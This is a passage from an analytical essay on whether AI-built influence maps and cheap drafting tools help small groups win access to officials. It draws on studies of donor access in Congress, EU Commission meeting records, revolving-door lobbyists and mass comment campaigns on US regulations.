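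Bergan and two colleagues tested officials more directly, in a survey experiment that MSUToday describes. They asked elected local policymakers across the US to judge an email from an imaginary constituent about raising the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought less of the writer's understanding, sincerity and strength of feeling, and were more likely to suspect a form letter. If the email cited a study, they gave the writer more credit for understanding the issue. A language model could help a small charity find such studies, though someone would need to check that they exist. But a better opinion of the writer does not mean that an official will vote differently.

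The research on voters is more relevant to campaigns that ask constituents to contact their legislators, but even there, changing people's opinions may not make them act. 50CAN describes two experiments, with a total of 101,451 people, in which an environmental group added to its usual message a paragraph about how climate change threatened either the reader's food or the reader's health. Both versions moved opinion in the group's favour, but petition signatures fell by 15% with the food paragraph and 13% with the health paragraph.

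Lobbyists can also tailor the help they offer or the policy itself, but none of these experiments tested either. Anyone with an influence map might have guessed that an exemption for Tennessee's ELVIS Act would appeal to Blackburn, but only someone with power over the bill's text, such as Ted Cruz, could offer it.

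## Do money and organisation decide who gets a hearing?

A group that has identified the right official still needs a meeting, and officials have time for few. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* (Liu, 2022) cites a congressional commission from the late 1970s, which found that the average US representative spent 1.1% of the working week with people from interest groups, or about 40 minutes in a sixty-hour week. If officials give that time to whoever is rich or well organised, a small group could know exactly whom to see and still gain little from it.

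### Donors and constituents

Donors seem to get more meetings with legislators, but the donations may not be the reason. People give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if no legislator cared about money. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment in the summer of 2013, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, which wanted Congress to ban a chemical.

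The experiment covered 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, CREDO found around a dozen supporters who had donated to political campaigns and would attend a meeting. It then emailed the representative's scheduler to request one. CREDO described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to 64 offices, which the researchers chose at random, and as "local constituents" to the other 127. The requests were otherwise identical, and neither version named the campaigns the visitors had supported.

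| Most senior person the office offered | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Policy aide, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Eight of the 64 offices offered donors a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, but only three of the 127 offered constituents one. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, although the fivefold ratio is imprecise because it comes from so few offices. Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, and that difference could easily be due to chance, so their clear advantage was in the seniority of the person they met.

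For both sets of visitors, CREDO took the schedulers' names and addresses from an almanac and a directory of congressional staff, and it asked every office for the most senior person available. Better knowledge of whom to ask therefore can't explain the donors' advantage. Even so, seven out of eight donor groups met neither the member nor the chief of staff.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about effects on policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as big for wealthy donors who give large sums and know the legislator personally, but they didn't test that. They also studied one liberal organisation and one American party, so the result may not hold in countries where campaigns cost less or the state pays for them. The reason for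 the effect is also unclear. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. Either way, a group whose supporters can't afford to donate is at the same disadvantage.

### Requests for council emails

An experiment on American local governments found no advantage for donors. In May 2019 three political scientists emailed one council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in five large states, asking for a copy of every email the member had received in the past week. They used invented names and randomly described the writer as either a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely to get a reply and 1.3 points less likely to get the requested emails, but both differences were well within the range of chance. Given the margin of error, donors are unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about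 4 points in getting replies.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Congress, too, donors were not clearly more likely to get some kind of meeting. Their advantage was in meeting more senior people, which the local experiment didn't measure. Most of the replies in that experiment came from staff, who can copy a week of emails without taking up a politician's time. The law also obliges municipalities to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can refuse a meeting for any reason. Few politicians would welcome a request for their correspondence, even from a donor. A council member may also value a frequent voter about as much as a donor.

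Legal knowledge did help. Emails that cited the state's freedom of information law, gave the deadline for a reply where there was one, and mentioned a lawyer were 9 percentage points more likely to get a reply and 5 points more likely to get the documents. A small group can learn for free which law to cite, so where it has a legal right to an answer, information can help it more than a record of donations.

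Liu studied lobbyists' disclosure reports instead of running an experiment. American law requires lobbyists with foreign clients to disclose both their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions. Liu used machine learning to find requests for access to members of Congress in thousands of these reports from 1998 to 2019, and to classify each request as a success or a failure. Lobbyists requested access almost exclusively from legislators to whom they had given money. Donors succeeded more often than non-donors, but only with legislators who shared their party and were ideologically similar. Donors also found it easier to see the legislator instead of an aide.

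Liu doesn't claim that the contributions caused the access, since lobbyists may give to legislators who would have met them anyway. But the pattern suggests that a lobbyist with money can use an influence map to decide who gets a contribution and, later, whom to ask for a meeting. A charity without money can use it only to decide whom to ask for a meeting.

### Who meets the European Commission

The commissioners who head the European Commission, the EU's executive, don't run for re-election, so they have no campaigns for lobbyists to fund. Organisations lobbying in Brussels instead spend mostly on staff, research and offices. The Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, and Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, collects them on a website called Integrity Watch.

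In *Who really has the EU's ear?*, Kergueno (2026) used the site's data from late April 2026, when the EU's lobbying register listed 17,269 organisations. The site had recorded 27,523 meetings since the present Commission took office in December 2024, counting each organisation at a meeting separately. About 3% of registered organisations, 500 in all, accounted for 47% of the meetings, or roughly 26 each. The others averaged less than one meeting each, and at least 2,000 of them must have had none. Some had registered only recently, and others may never have asked for one.

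NGOs made up 27% of the register but had 16% of the meetings, so the average NGO had about half as many meetings as the average organisation of another kind. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests. Even the 16% may overstate civil society's access, because organisations choose their own category. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) reports that the only NGO among President Ursula von der Leyen's first three published meetings was the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual gathering of business leaders in Davos.

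Each commissioner also has a cabinet, a personal office of political advisers. The news outlet Table.Media analysed the cabinets' meetings in 2025, as reported by The Good Lobby (2026), an organisation that helps non-profits with lobbying. Companies had 40% of the meetings, trade associations 29% and NGOs 16%. The NGO share had been 22% in von der Leyen's first term. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026) links the change to the new Commission's focus on competitiveness.

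The 22% was a recent high. According to the news site Brussels Signal, the NGO share was 15.9% under the previous president, Jean-Claude Juncker, and rose to 22.2% between 2019 and 2024, when the Commission was working on its Green Deal climate laws. The number of NGO meetings rose by only 8%, to 2,747. The share rose mostly because meetings with companies fell by 28% and meetings with business associations fell by 31%. If the number of other meetings had stayed the same, the NGO share would have reached only about 17%.

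Resources don't explain these swings well. The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* reports that the biggest corporate spenders increased their lobbying budgets by half from 2020 to 2025. More than three quarters of that increase came before the last twelve months, so for much of that period companies were spending more while the Commission was meeting them less than it had under Juncker. More likely, officials writing climate laws wanted to hear from climate groups, and officials cutting regulation now want to hear from firms. The cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU rules, held 84% of its 2025 meetings with businesses or professional associations and 7% with NGOs.

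Political decisions can also change how much money groups have. Brussels Signal reports that the European Commission gave €625,000 to the European office of the environmental group WWF for one programme. Trindade Pereira (2025) describes efforts by the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, to stop NGOs from using such grants to influence policy.

In the Parliament, who gets a meeting also depends on who is in office. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025) found that members on the left met civil society groups more, while those on the right preferred industry. Of the 20 organisations with the most meetings, 14 were commercial interests.

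### Commissioners, advisers and civil servants

Business has a bigger advantage with some officials than with others. *Lobbying the executive branch* (Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues, 2022) examines Commission meetings between November 2014 and February 2021. Of 10,243 groups on the register, 3,359 business groups and NGOs had met at least one top official. The study estimates how likely each of these groups was to have met each kind of official, allowing for differences in resources, experience and range of interests.

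Business groups had a 33.3% chance of having met a director-general, the civil servant who runs a department, compared with 23.5% for NGOs. For advisers in the cabinets, the figures were 80.9% and 75.5%. For commissioners they were nearly equal, at 55.8% and 55.4%. Groups with more resources had a better chance of having met each of the three.

Albareda and colleagues suggest that civil servants work out of public view and want technical information, which firms have from their everyday business. Commissioners are more visible and want to look even-handed. They may therefore leave some meetings with businesses to their advisers, in which case equal access to commissioners would partly be for show. The researchers advise NGOs to approach advisers more often. An influence map could show this to an NGO that has concentrated on commissioners, though the NGO would still need useful information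 to offer the advisers.

Big companies employ staff to follow policy, write briefs, commission studies and advise on political strategy. *Investing in Political Expertise* (Hall and Sun, 2026) used LinkedIn profiles to count them. The average firm in a panel of 10,000 had about 1.5 such employees and 0.68 lobbyists, while the average Fortune 100 company had about 52 such employees and 18 lobbyists. The count is rough, because it relies on job titles and nobody knows how these employees divide their time. Firms that lobbied more also had larger policy teams, which suggests that policy staff and lobbyists complement each other. AI could do some of a policy team's monitoring for a small group, but large companies' policy teams can use AI too, and those companies also have lobbyists who can use the teams' work.

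Smaller groups can send written comments, which US agencies must invite before issuing most rules. But open participation doesn't seem to make up for unequal access. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy* examined more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful at changing the rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* finds a similar pattern at the Securities and Exchange Commission, but adds that an agency may have good reasons for siding with one group.

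Libgober (2023) found that firms that submitted comments or met privately with regulators while the Dodd-Frank rules were being written had higher stock market returns than expected. But only those that had met regulators outperformed their most similar competitors. Firms may have sought meetings when they had most to gain, so the meetings may not have caused the higher returns. Still, AI that makes comments easier to write may mostly help small groups participate in the less valuable way.

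### Asking and being refused

Meeting records don't show whether officials turn NGOs away, because a group's share of meetings depends on both how often it asks and how often officials agree. NGOs had 16% of the meetings with the Commission. If they also made 16% of the requests, officials accepted their requests as often as everyone else's. If they made 27% of the requests, matching their share of the register, officials accepted theirs only about half as often. The published figures leave out refusals, so they fit either case. Albareda and colleagues can't tell which is true either, and they point out that many registered groups concentrate on other EU institutions.

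The American studies separate differences in who asks for a meeting from differences in how offices respond. In the CREDO experiment every office got the same request, so the difference in seniority came from how offices treated the visitors. In Liu's records much of the difference arose earlier, because lobbyists rarely approached legislators to whom they hadn't given money. Unequal treatment can also discourage requests. A charity that expects a refusal may not ask, and an analyst would then mistake its silence for a lack of interest.

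Under Chile's lobbying law, an official who has met one interest group about a subject can't refuse to meet another group about it. People request meetings online, and officials in most of the government have three working days to accept the request, refuse it or pass it to a colleague. But the public registers list only the meetings that took place. The OECD's *The Regulation of Lobbying and Influence in Chile* recommends publishing refusals too, so that outsiders can check whether officials follow the equal-treatment rule.

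Making it easier to request a meeting helps the strong as well as the weak. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, tells American companies that they can use the same system to request meetings with Chilean officials, without registering in advance or being citizens.

### Two uses for meeting records

Governments publish records of officials' meetings so that the public can see who has access, but lobbyists can use the same records to decide whom to approach. The *Commission Stakeholder Outreach Index* uses more than 7,000 meeting declarations from November 2024 to February 2026 to rank 26 commissioners and the 20 cabinet members who scored highest for meeting outside organisations. It was produced by EU Matrix, a research firm that also offers tailored research. A lobbyist interested in AI can learn from the index that Dragos Tudorache, who helped steer the EU's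 AI Act through the Parliament, now advises the industry commissioner, Stéphane Séjourné. Tudorache had met 134 organisations, including tech companies and digital rights groups.

The index suits large organisations better than small ones. Its formula gives 10 points for a meeting with an organisation that declares at least 50 full-time staff on the register, and about 2.6 if it declares only one person. Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, therefore ranks just above Henna Virkkunen, who covers digital policy, even though Virkkunen and her cabinet held more meetings. A charity would do better with a list of officials who often see small groups. An AI system could do most of the compiling from the same public records.

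The records are messy, however. Porche found that members of the European Parliament typed in the organisation's name by hand for about half of their meetings, so Transparency International, for example, appears under several names. Language models are well suited to matching these variants, which would help both watchdogs and lobbyists. Some meetings are probably missing from the records. A year after the 2024 election, 88 members had not published any, and the rules cover only scheduled meetings.

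Disclosure also lets opponents watch each other. A trade association that checks Integrity Watch, which updates daily, can see that a charity has met an adviser and ask to give its own side. Organisations with more staff will probably react faster. But small groups would be worse off without disclosure, because well-connected lobbyists can often find out who is meeting whom by asking around.

### What better information could change

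Some groups get no hearing because they ask the wrong person or never ask, and better information could help them. In the present Commission's early months, its trade department reported few meetings while the trade commissioner's cabinet reported many, according to EU Matrix's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025). A newcomer that wrote only to the department might conclude that nobody was interested. Information can also show a group when its issue is in favour, as climate was after 2019, and which laws give it a right to an answer. Nobody knows how much of the access gap comes from such mistakes, because the Commission doesn't publish the requests it receives.

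Information does much less to reduce unequal treatment. CREDO wrote to the right person, but visitors it described as constituents had about a 1 in 42 chance of being offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with 1 in 8 for those it described as donors. A group without donors could get as many senior meetings by asking five times as many offices, but that doesn't help if the decision depends on one senator.

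As more groups learn whom to ask, officials will also have to refuse more of them. Liu describes past contributions as a shortcut that legislators use to choose among people who want meetings, and more requests would give them more reason to use it. Better information should therefore help small groups most where officials have to treat requests equally, as in Chile, or want to appear to treat them equally, as commissioners apparently do.

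## Can a map replace personal connections?

An organisation that hires a lobbyist may be paying for knowledge of who matters, for expertise in a subject such as drug pricing, or for the lobbyist's relationship with a particular official. An influence map supplies only the first of these. If clients mostly pay for relationships, a cheap map saves a small group little of the cost of a good lobbyist.

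Lobbyists disagree about whether they mainly sell expertise or connections. *The Power of K Street* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen) cites a 1989 survey in which lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and procedure above personal connections. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes the opposite view, that "contacts, contacts, contacts" are what count. Because lobbyists have an obvious reason to emphasize expertise in public, economists have looked at what clients pay for.

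### When the senator leaves

Former congressional aides may earn well as lobbyists because of whom they know in Congress, or because they are able and understand how it works. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal et al., 2012) separated the two explanations by tracking the revenue of former Senate aides when the senator they had worked for left office. The lobbyist then loses a connection in the Senate but still knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure.

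When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked as that senator's aides lost 24% of their revenue on average. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, and it lasted at least three years. The drop came suddenly when the senator left and didn't continue an earlier decline. This suggests that the loss wasn't simply the result of weaker aides working for senators whose careers were fading. According to a passage from the paper quoted in *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, revenue also fell sharply in a small set of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. Lobbyists lost more when the senator was senior or sat on powerful committees.

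The 24% drop in revenue reflects more than the loss of a friendship, because a senator's exit also makes the lobbyist's private knowledge of that senator worthless, such as which aide the senator trusts. A good map might contain some of that knowledge. But most former aides still know other people in Congress, so the drop understates the value of all their connections. Revenue is also different from influence. Draca (2012) concedes in *The revolving door* that there is no direct evidence that clients get better laws for their money, and argues only that clients must believe they do.

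A 2007 law provides another way to separate the value of contact from the value of knowledge. For a year after leaving, aides who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary were barred from contacting their old employers in Congress. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that staffers kept their pay below that threshold. The ban would not have affected what they knew, so if they gave up salary to avoid it, they must have expected contact itself to be worth money.

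### Following politicians to new subjects

Bertrand and colleagues studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. The median donation was only $500, an amount anyone in the business could afford, so they take a donation as a sign of an existing relationship. The measure is rough, and picks up only about 40% of the pairs of former aides and their employers in Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' data.

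When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them into new subjects. If lobbyists sold only expertise, a health lobbyist would stick to health when a friendly member of Congress moved from a health committee to a defence one. The overlap between the politicians' new subjects and the lobbyists' new subjects was 17% to 77% higher for connected lobbyists, depending on the statistical controls. Only lobbyists from the politician's own party followed.

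Expertise mattered too. Bertrand and colleagues defined a specialist as a lobbyist who did at least a quarter of each year's work, by value, on the same issue. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the other party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. Politicians apparently listen to some opponents who know a subject well. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59%.

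Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. The price of a lobbying assignment was 8% to 10% higher if the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, and 3% to 5% higher if it included a specialist. On an average assignment of $63,200, that is roughly $5,100 to $6,300 for the connection and $1,900 to $3,200 for the expertise. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what individual lobbyists added as they moved between teams, specialists earned no premium. When spending on an issue boomed, non-specialists began lobbying on it and the specialists' average revenue didn't rise.

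Expertise may be cheap because many people can supply it, or because a firm can borrow it from a university when needed, so its low price doesn't mean it is useless. In that case, AI research tools would be lowering the price of what was already the cheaper part of lobbying.

LaPira and Thomas (2014), in *Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at clients. In a sample of about 1,600 lobbyists, former senior congressional staffers served clients from a wider range of industries than lobbyists who had never worked in government. Subject experts would tend to attract similar clients, so LaPira and Thomas infer that these staffers sell access. That inference is uncertain, because someone who knows how a spending bill moves through committee could help both a hospital and a shipyard without using personal contacts.

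### Friends in government and unregistered advisers

Some lobbyists move in the other direction, from lobbying firms into government. *Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) identified 815 who left 412 firms for jobs in Congress or federal agencies between 2001 and 2020. After a lobbyist left for government, the firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, compared with similar firms. The increase is hard to attribute to expertise, because the firm had lost that person's expertise and gained a contact in government. The money came mostly from existing clients. More than 35% of these lobbyists later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of those returned to their old firm. Campaign Legal Center's *Stopping the Revolving Door* (2026) counted at least 47 former lobbyists whom the Trump administration had nominated or appointed to senior posts by April 2026.

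Other former officials work for lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists, and nobody systematically checks whether they lobby little enough to be exempt. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023) found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when an unregistered former member of Congress or senior staffer joined, mainly because the firm won new clients. Other unregistered employees had no strong effect on revenue. The increase was about what a middling registered lobbyist brings in, which is surprising for people who supposedly spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying. Most of these former members and staffers worked at large firms.

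| Change or characteristic | What researchers measured | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| The senator a lobbyist once worked for leaves office | The lobbyist's revenue | −24% |
| Team includes someone connected to a relevant politician | Price of the assignment | +8% to +10% |
| Team includes a specialist in the issue | Price of the assignment | +3% to +5% |
| A firm's lobbyist takes a government job | The firm's revenue | +36% |
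| An unregistered former official joins a firm | The firm's lobbying revenue | +10% to +20% |

A map built from the lobbying register would miss unregistered advisers and many other ties. For *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas had student assistants search databases, LinkedIn profiles and company websites for the careers of 749 lobbyists. They found that 56% had worked for the federal government, though official disclosures showed this for only 23%. AI systems could do such searches cheaply, and a charity could then see why officials return a rival lobbyist's calls. But a list of where former aides work is most useful to an organisation that can afford to hire one.

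### Written rules

Dwidar and Thomas found that interest groups with more former officials among their lobbyists had no more success when they commented on federal agencies' draft rules, contrary to what the researchers expected. They collected 1,849 comments that 50 groups had sent to 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016, and used plagiarism software to count how many words of each comment reappeared in the final rule, in matching phrases of at least six words. Groups that employed former agency staff had no more success either, but there were only 49 such lobbyists, too few for a strong test.

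Dwidar and Thomas raise the possibility that connections influenced rules earlier, before agencies published drafts. Agencies often consult selected outsiders at that stage, and a group that has shaped the draft has less need to comment on it. They often invite business, trade and professional groups to these early talks, and such groups employed 84% of the former officials in the sample. The study's method also leaves out comments that persuaded an agency to drop a rule, though agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposals.

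Private contact seems to matter in rulemaking too, judging by the stock returns of firms that met with the Dodd-Frank regulators. Lowry and Volkova report a similar pattern for firms that lobby while agencies are writing rules, though again it is unclear whether the lobbying is the cause. They also report that firms under investigation often get more lenient treatment if they lobby.

When former officials do help with agencies, it may be because of what they know. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. They read this as a sign that the companies were gaining knowledge. Much of it is probably inside information that a map of public records wouldn't contain.

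Connections seem to matter less in agencies than in Congress. Egerod and McCrain found that having a former employee in a congressional office raised a firm's revenue by about 40%, compared with about 20% for having one in an agency. Agency officials must answer written arguments and may have to defend their decisions in court, so they have some reason to read a good comment from a stranger. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* summarises work by Dwidar showing that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A map could help a small group find partners for such a coalition. The same summary describes Rachel Potter's finding that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and allow little time for comment. A group with two employees might need an AI system to help it read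 the rule and draft a reply in time.

Mapping and drafting tools can therefore do more to narrow the gap between groups in written rulemaking than in a legislature, at least once a draft is public. In Dwidar and Thomas's sample, longer comments had more success, perhaps because they contained more evidence. But longer comments also have more text to match, and the statistical adjustment for length may not separate these two explanations. If detail helps, AI makes it easier to produce, although a long comment full of errors would not help a group. The earlier evidence that wealthier organisations had more success in changing financial rules is a reason to expect only modest gains.

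### What Canadian lobbyists say

Lobbyists who talked to the journalist Jesse Cnockaert for a Canadian trade publication were confident that AI would not replace them. In *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026), Rob LeForte, who runs First Lake Solutions, says that much about politicians, and especially about their staff and civil servants, "will never find its way online". Lobbyists learn these things over coffee or at receptions. Muhammad Ali of Crestview Strategy uses AI to summarise what a politician has said about an issue over time, but thinks a lobbyist still has to fit the argument to the politician's personality.

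These people sell relationships, so we would expect them to call relationships irreplaceable. Christian von Donat of Impact Public Affairs, who says the same, doesn't use ChatGPT or have AI compile data, and so has little experience of what it can do. Still, LeForte's point about missing information fits the evidence that public records leave out most private contact. Ali's admission also matters, because clients once had to pay a person to summarise a politician's record.

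Chris Moffatt Armes, who founded the monitoring tool PoliTraQ, sees AI as a way for non-profits and small teams to keep up with information. Moffatt Armes has a commercial interest in this claim, which is about research, the area where small groups most plausibly gain. Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, warns that AI often confuses federal lobbying rules with those of other jurisdictions. A charity without a lawyer is more likely to repeat that mistake than a large firm.

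New lobbyists have traditionally started by monitoring debates and compiling notes, then moved on to meeting clients. Von Donat has heard of firms using AI for that early work and expects fewer openings for young political staff. If that happens, fewer people may get the chance to build relationships, which would make those who already have them more valuable.

### Private knowledge and trust

A connected lobbyist sells private knowledge about an official and access to the official's trust. Maps should gradually make the knowledge less valuable, but a charity can't gain an official's trust by learning that he is important. Bertrand and colleagues quote John Boehner, a Republican congressman who later became Speaker of the House, saying in 2006 that many visiting lobbyists were "complete mysteries to us". Boehner said that without long-standing personal relationships, members of Congress could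 not tell the honest lobbyists from the others.

Cheap maps may raise the price of hiring people whom politicians already trust. Suppose ten organisations learn from their maps that one senator will decide the fate of a bill, and only three of that senator's former aides work as lobbyists. All ten may want to hire them, and the richest can outbid the rest. So far there is no sign that demand for connections is falling. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026) counted 866 members of Congress and staffers who moved into lobbying in 2025, a record and 60% more than in 2024. Such moves usually increase in the year after a presidential election, so AI may not have contributed to the rise.

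In legislatures, then, personal connections mainly complement maps, and well-resourced interests can buy more connections. But a map can also reveal connections that a small group already has. A parents' organisation with 3,000 members might include a senator's former neighbour or a committee aide's sister without its head office knowing. Finding that person would cost far less than hiring a former aide, though the organisation would need its members' permission to search for these connections.

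Researchers could test whether maps are replacing connections by repeating the study of departing senators with data from the years since language models became common. If clients now need former aides less, those aides should lose less than 24% of their revenue when their senator leaves.

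## Have cheaper political tools helped small groups?

People were arguing about whether cheap tools help political outsiders long before language models existed. In the 1990s, optimists expected the internet to bring equalisation. A website or mass email would cost a small group no more than a large one, so the gap between them would narrow. In 2000, the political scientists Michael Margolis and David Resnick argued that politics online comes to resemble politics offline, because established parties and organisations already have the money, staff and audience to use new tools better. This view became known as normalisation. Equalisation is a levelling effect, while normalisation covers both an amplifying effect and no change.

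### Who organises mass comments

The best evidence on interest groups comes from public comments on draft US regulations. Once people could comment online, an organisation could get thousands of supporters to do so at little cost. *Public Pressure*, a study of millions of comments from 2005 to 2020, examines which organisations did this. It matches comments to campaigns using the kind of text comparison that detects plagiarism, then classifies the groups behind each campaign.

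Public interest organisations mobilised most mass comments to agencies, even though well-resourced interests dominate other lobbying of agencies. They usually did so to draw wider attention to a decision that insiders would otherwise have dominated. Astroturf campaigns, in which a private interest poses as a popular movement, were rare and arose almost exclusively in opposition to a large public interest campaign.

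But just 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the comments. Most of them lobbied in the same coalitions and concentrated on a small share of rules. Cheap commenting therefore seems to have helped large advocacy groups against business but not done much for small groups. Sending a comment costs almost nothing, but a campaign still needs staff and supporters to contact. A local charity benefits mainly when one of those 100 organisations takes up its issue.

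These figures measure participation, not influence. They also end in 2020, so they cover a period when sending messages had become cheap but writing thousands of different ones was still expensive.

### Maps and tools for outsiders

Commercial platforms sell influence maps, but watchdogs and campaigners give some away. Stonestreet's *Corporate lobbying influence on human rights legislation* presents Social LobbyMap, a free database that scores companies and trade associations on how much their lobbying supports human rights laws. The Spanish company Acciona Energia scores 90 for its own lobbying, while the insurer Allianz scores 37. A separate score covers a company's ties to trade associations, and Acciona Energia's is lower, at 75. A charity could use these scores to look for a corporate ally, which may help it a lot if poor groups often win by being on the same side as rich ones.

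*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is a free map, still in testing, of people and groups who could shape American AI policy. It covers congressional offices, AI companies, unions, investors and foundations. Its makers hope to find partnerships across ideological lines. They ask the public to suggest names, which probably favours people who are already well known.

Officials can also use language analysis to understand groups they tend to overlook. In The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Language to Identify Stakeholders*, the legal scholar Fabiana Di Porto describes a test on replies to the EU consultations that led to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Software grouped respondents by how they used key terms, which produced three clusters: individuals and very small organisations, small organisations, and medium to large ones. The clusters differed significantly in how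 they understood words such as "gatekeepers" and "self-regulation", so an official who assumed that everyone meant the same thing would misread some respondents.

But everyone in that test had already replied to a consultation. An agency would need other sources to find groups that hadn't, and Di Porto suggests social media posts as one. The test showed that the method is feasible, but it didn't measure whether it brought in new participants or changed a rule. Nobody has measured either effect for the two public maps.

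Objector, a British service, scans a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters to send and speeches to give to the planning committee. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a *Guardian* report that describes how the service works. Hannah and Paul George, who live in Kent, designed Objector after opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning process. With Objector, a household can prepare an objection in minutes without a lawyer. But experts told the *Guardian* that if many households do this, the planning system could grind to a halt.

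### Congestion

When contacting officials becomes easy, they receive more messages than they can read. They have to choose which ones to read, and they are likely to favour those from people they know or can identify.

Suppose an office can read 100 messages a week and receives 50, 20 from familiar lobbyists and 30 from strangers. It reads them all. Then AI tools raise the number of messages from strangers to 980. If the office still reads all the lobbyists' messages first, it has time for 80 of the others, so the chance that it reads any one stranger's message falls from 100% to about 8%. A stranger who sends eight messages has a roughly even chance that the office will read at least one. But if every stranger sends eight, that chance falls back to about 8%, and the office receives 7,840 messages from strangers.

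Officials can avoid some of this if they can recognise mass-produced messages. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that an astroturf campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them. A single college student who supported net neutrality used a script to generate another 7 million. Cheap tools let one student nearly match an organised campaign, but only in producing fake comments. The manipulation was easy to detect because seven texts accounted for 38% of the comments and only 6% were unique, though that 6% still amounted to about 1.3 million comments.

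Language models can make every message different. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would notice that a model had written to them. They had students write letters on six issues and used these to prompt GPT-3, an early language model, to write similar ones. They then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by the model. Reply rates differed by only 2% overall. They were virtually identical on gun control and health policy, while the model's letters did about 4% worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. One legislator did become suspicious of an email from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, but current models rarely make such mistakes.

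This is good news for small groups whose supporters have real concerns but write badly, because letters written by a model got nearly as many replies as letters written by students. The experiment doesn't show what happens when offices are flooded with letters, since each legislator received only about five emails. Its main lesson about such floods is that offices can't easily tell real letters from manufactured ones by reading them.

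Kreps and Kriner expect officials to respond by paying less attention to the volume of mail and more to polls and town meetings. That wouldn't necessarily favour insiders, since a good poll includes people who would never write a letter. But *Public Pressure* points out that many rulemaking questions have no matching poll. On an obscure rule, an official who stops trusting the mail may have little to rely on except familiar contacts.

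Federal agencies already give little weight to the number of comments they receive. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla et al., 2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on Environmental Protection Agency rules between 2012 and 2016. The campaigns got a limited procedural response but no substantive one. A summary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the agency's review of campaigns as detailed, so the lack of effect can't simply be because officials didn't read them. A more likely reason is that an agency has to answer arguments, and 10,000 copies of a letter contain no more arguments than one copy. According to *Public Pressure*, related research found that comments by lawyers and other professionals were more closely associated with policy change than form letters were. A small group would probably do better to write one well-researched comment than to send thousands of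 form letters.

The Center for Progressive Reform objects when comments are dismissed because a group suggested the wording. Well-funded organisations also get their wording from others, by paying professionals to write their comments. Similarly, Di Porto warns that software that removes duplicates may treat a mass campaign as a single comment and so misrepresent the level of public support.

AI may make a large volume of messages harder to ignore. If a campaign turns 10,000 copies of one letter into 10,000 different arguments, an agency can no longer answer them all with one reply. That could delay a rule even if none of the arguments is good, which would help whoever prefers the existing policy. There is less evidence for the last step in the congestion argument, because none of these studies compares whom officials listened to before and after a flood of messages.

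### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

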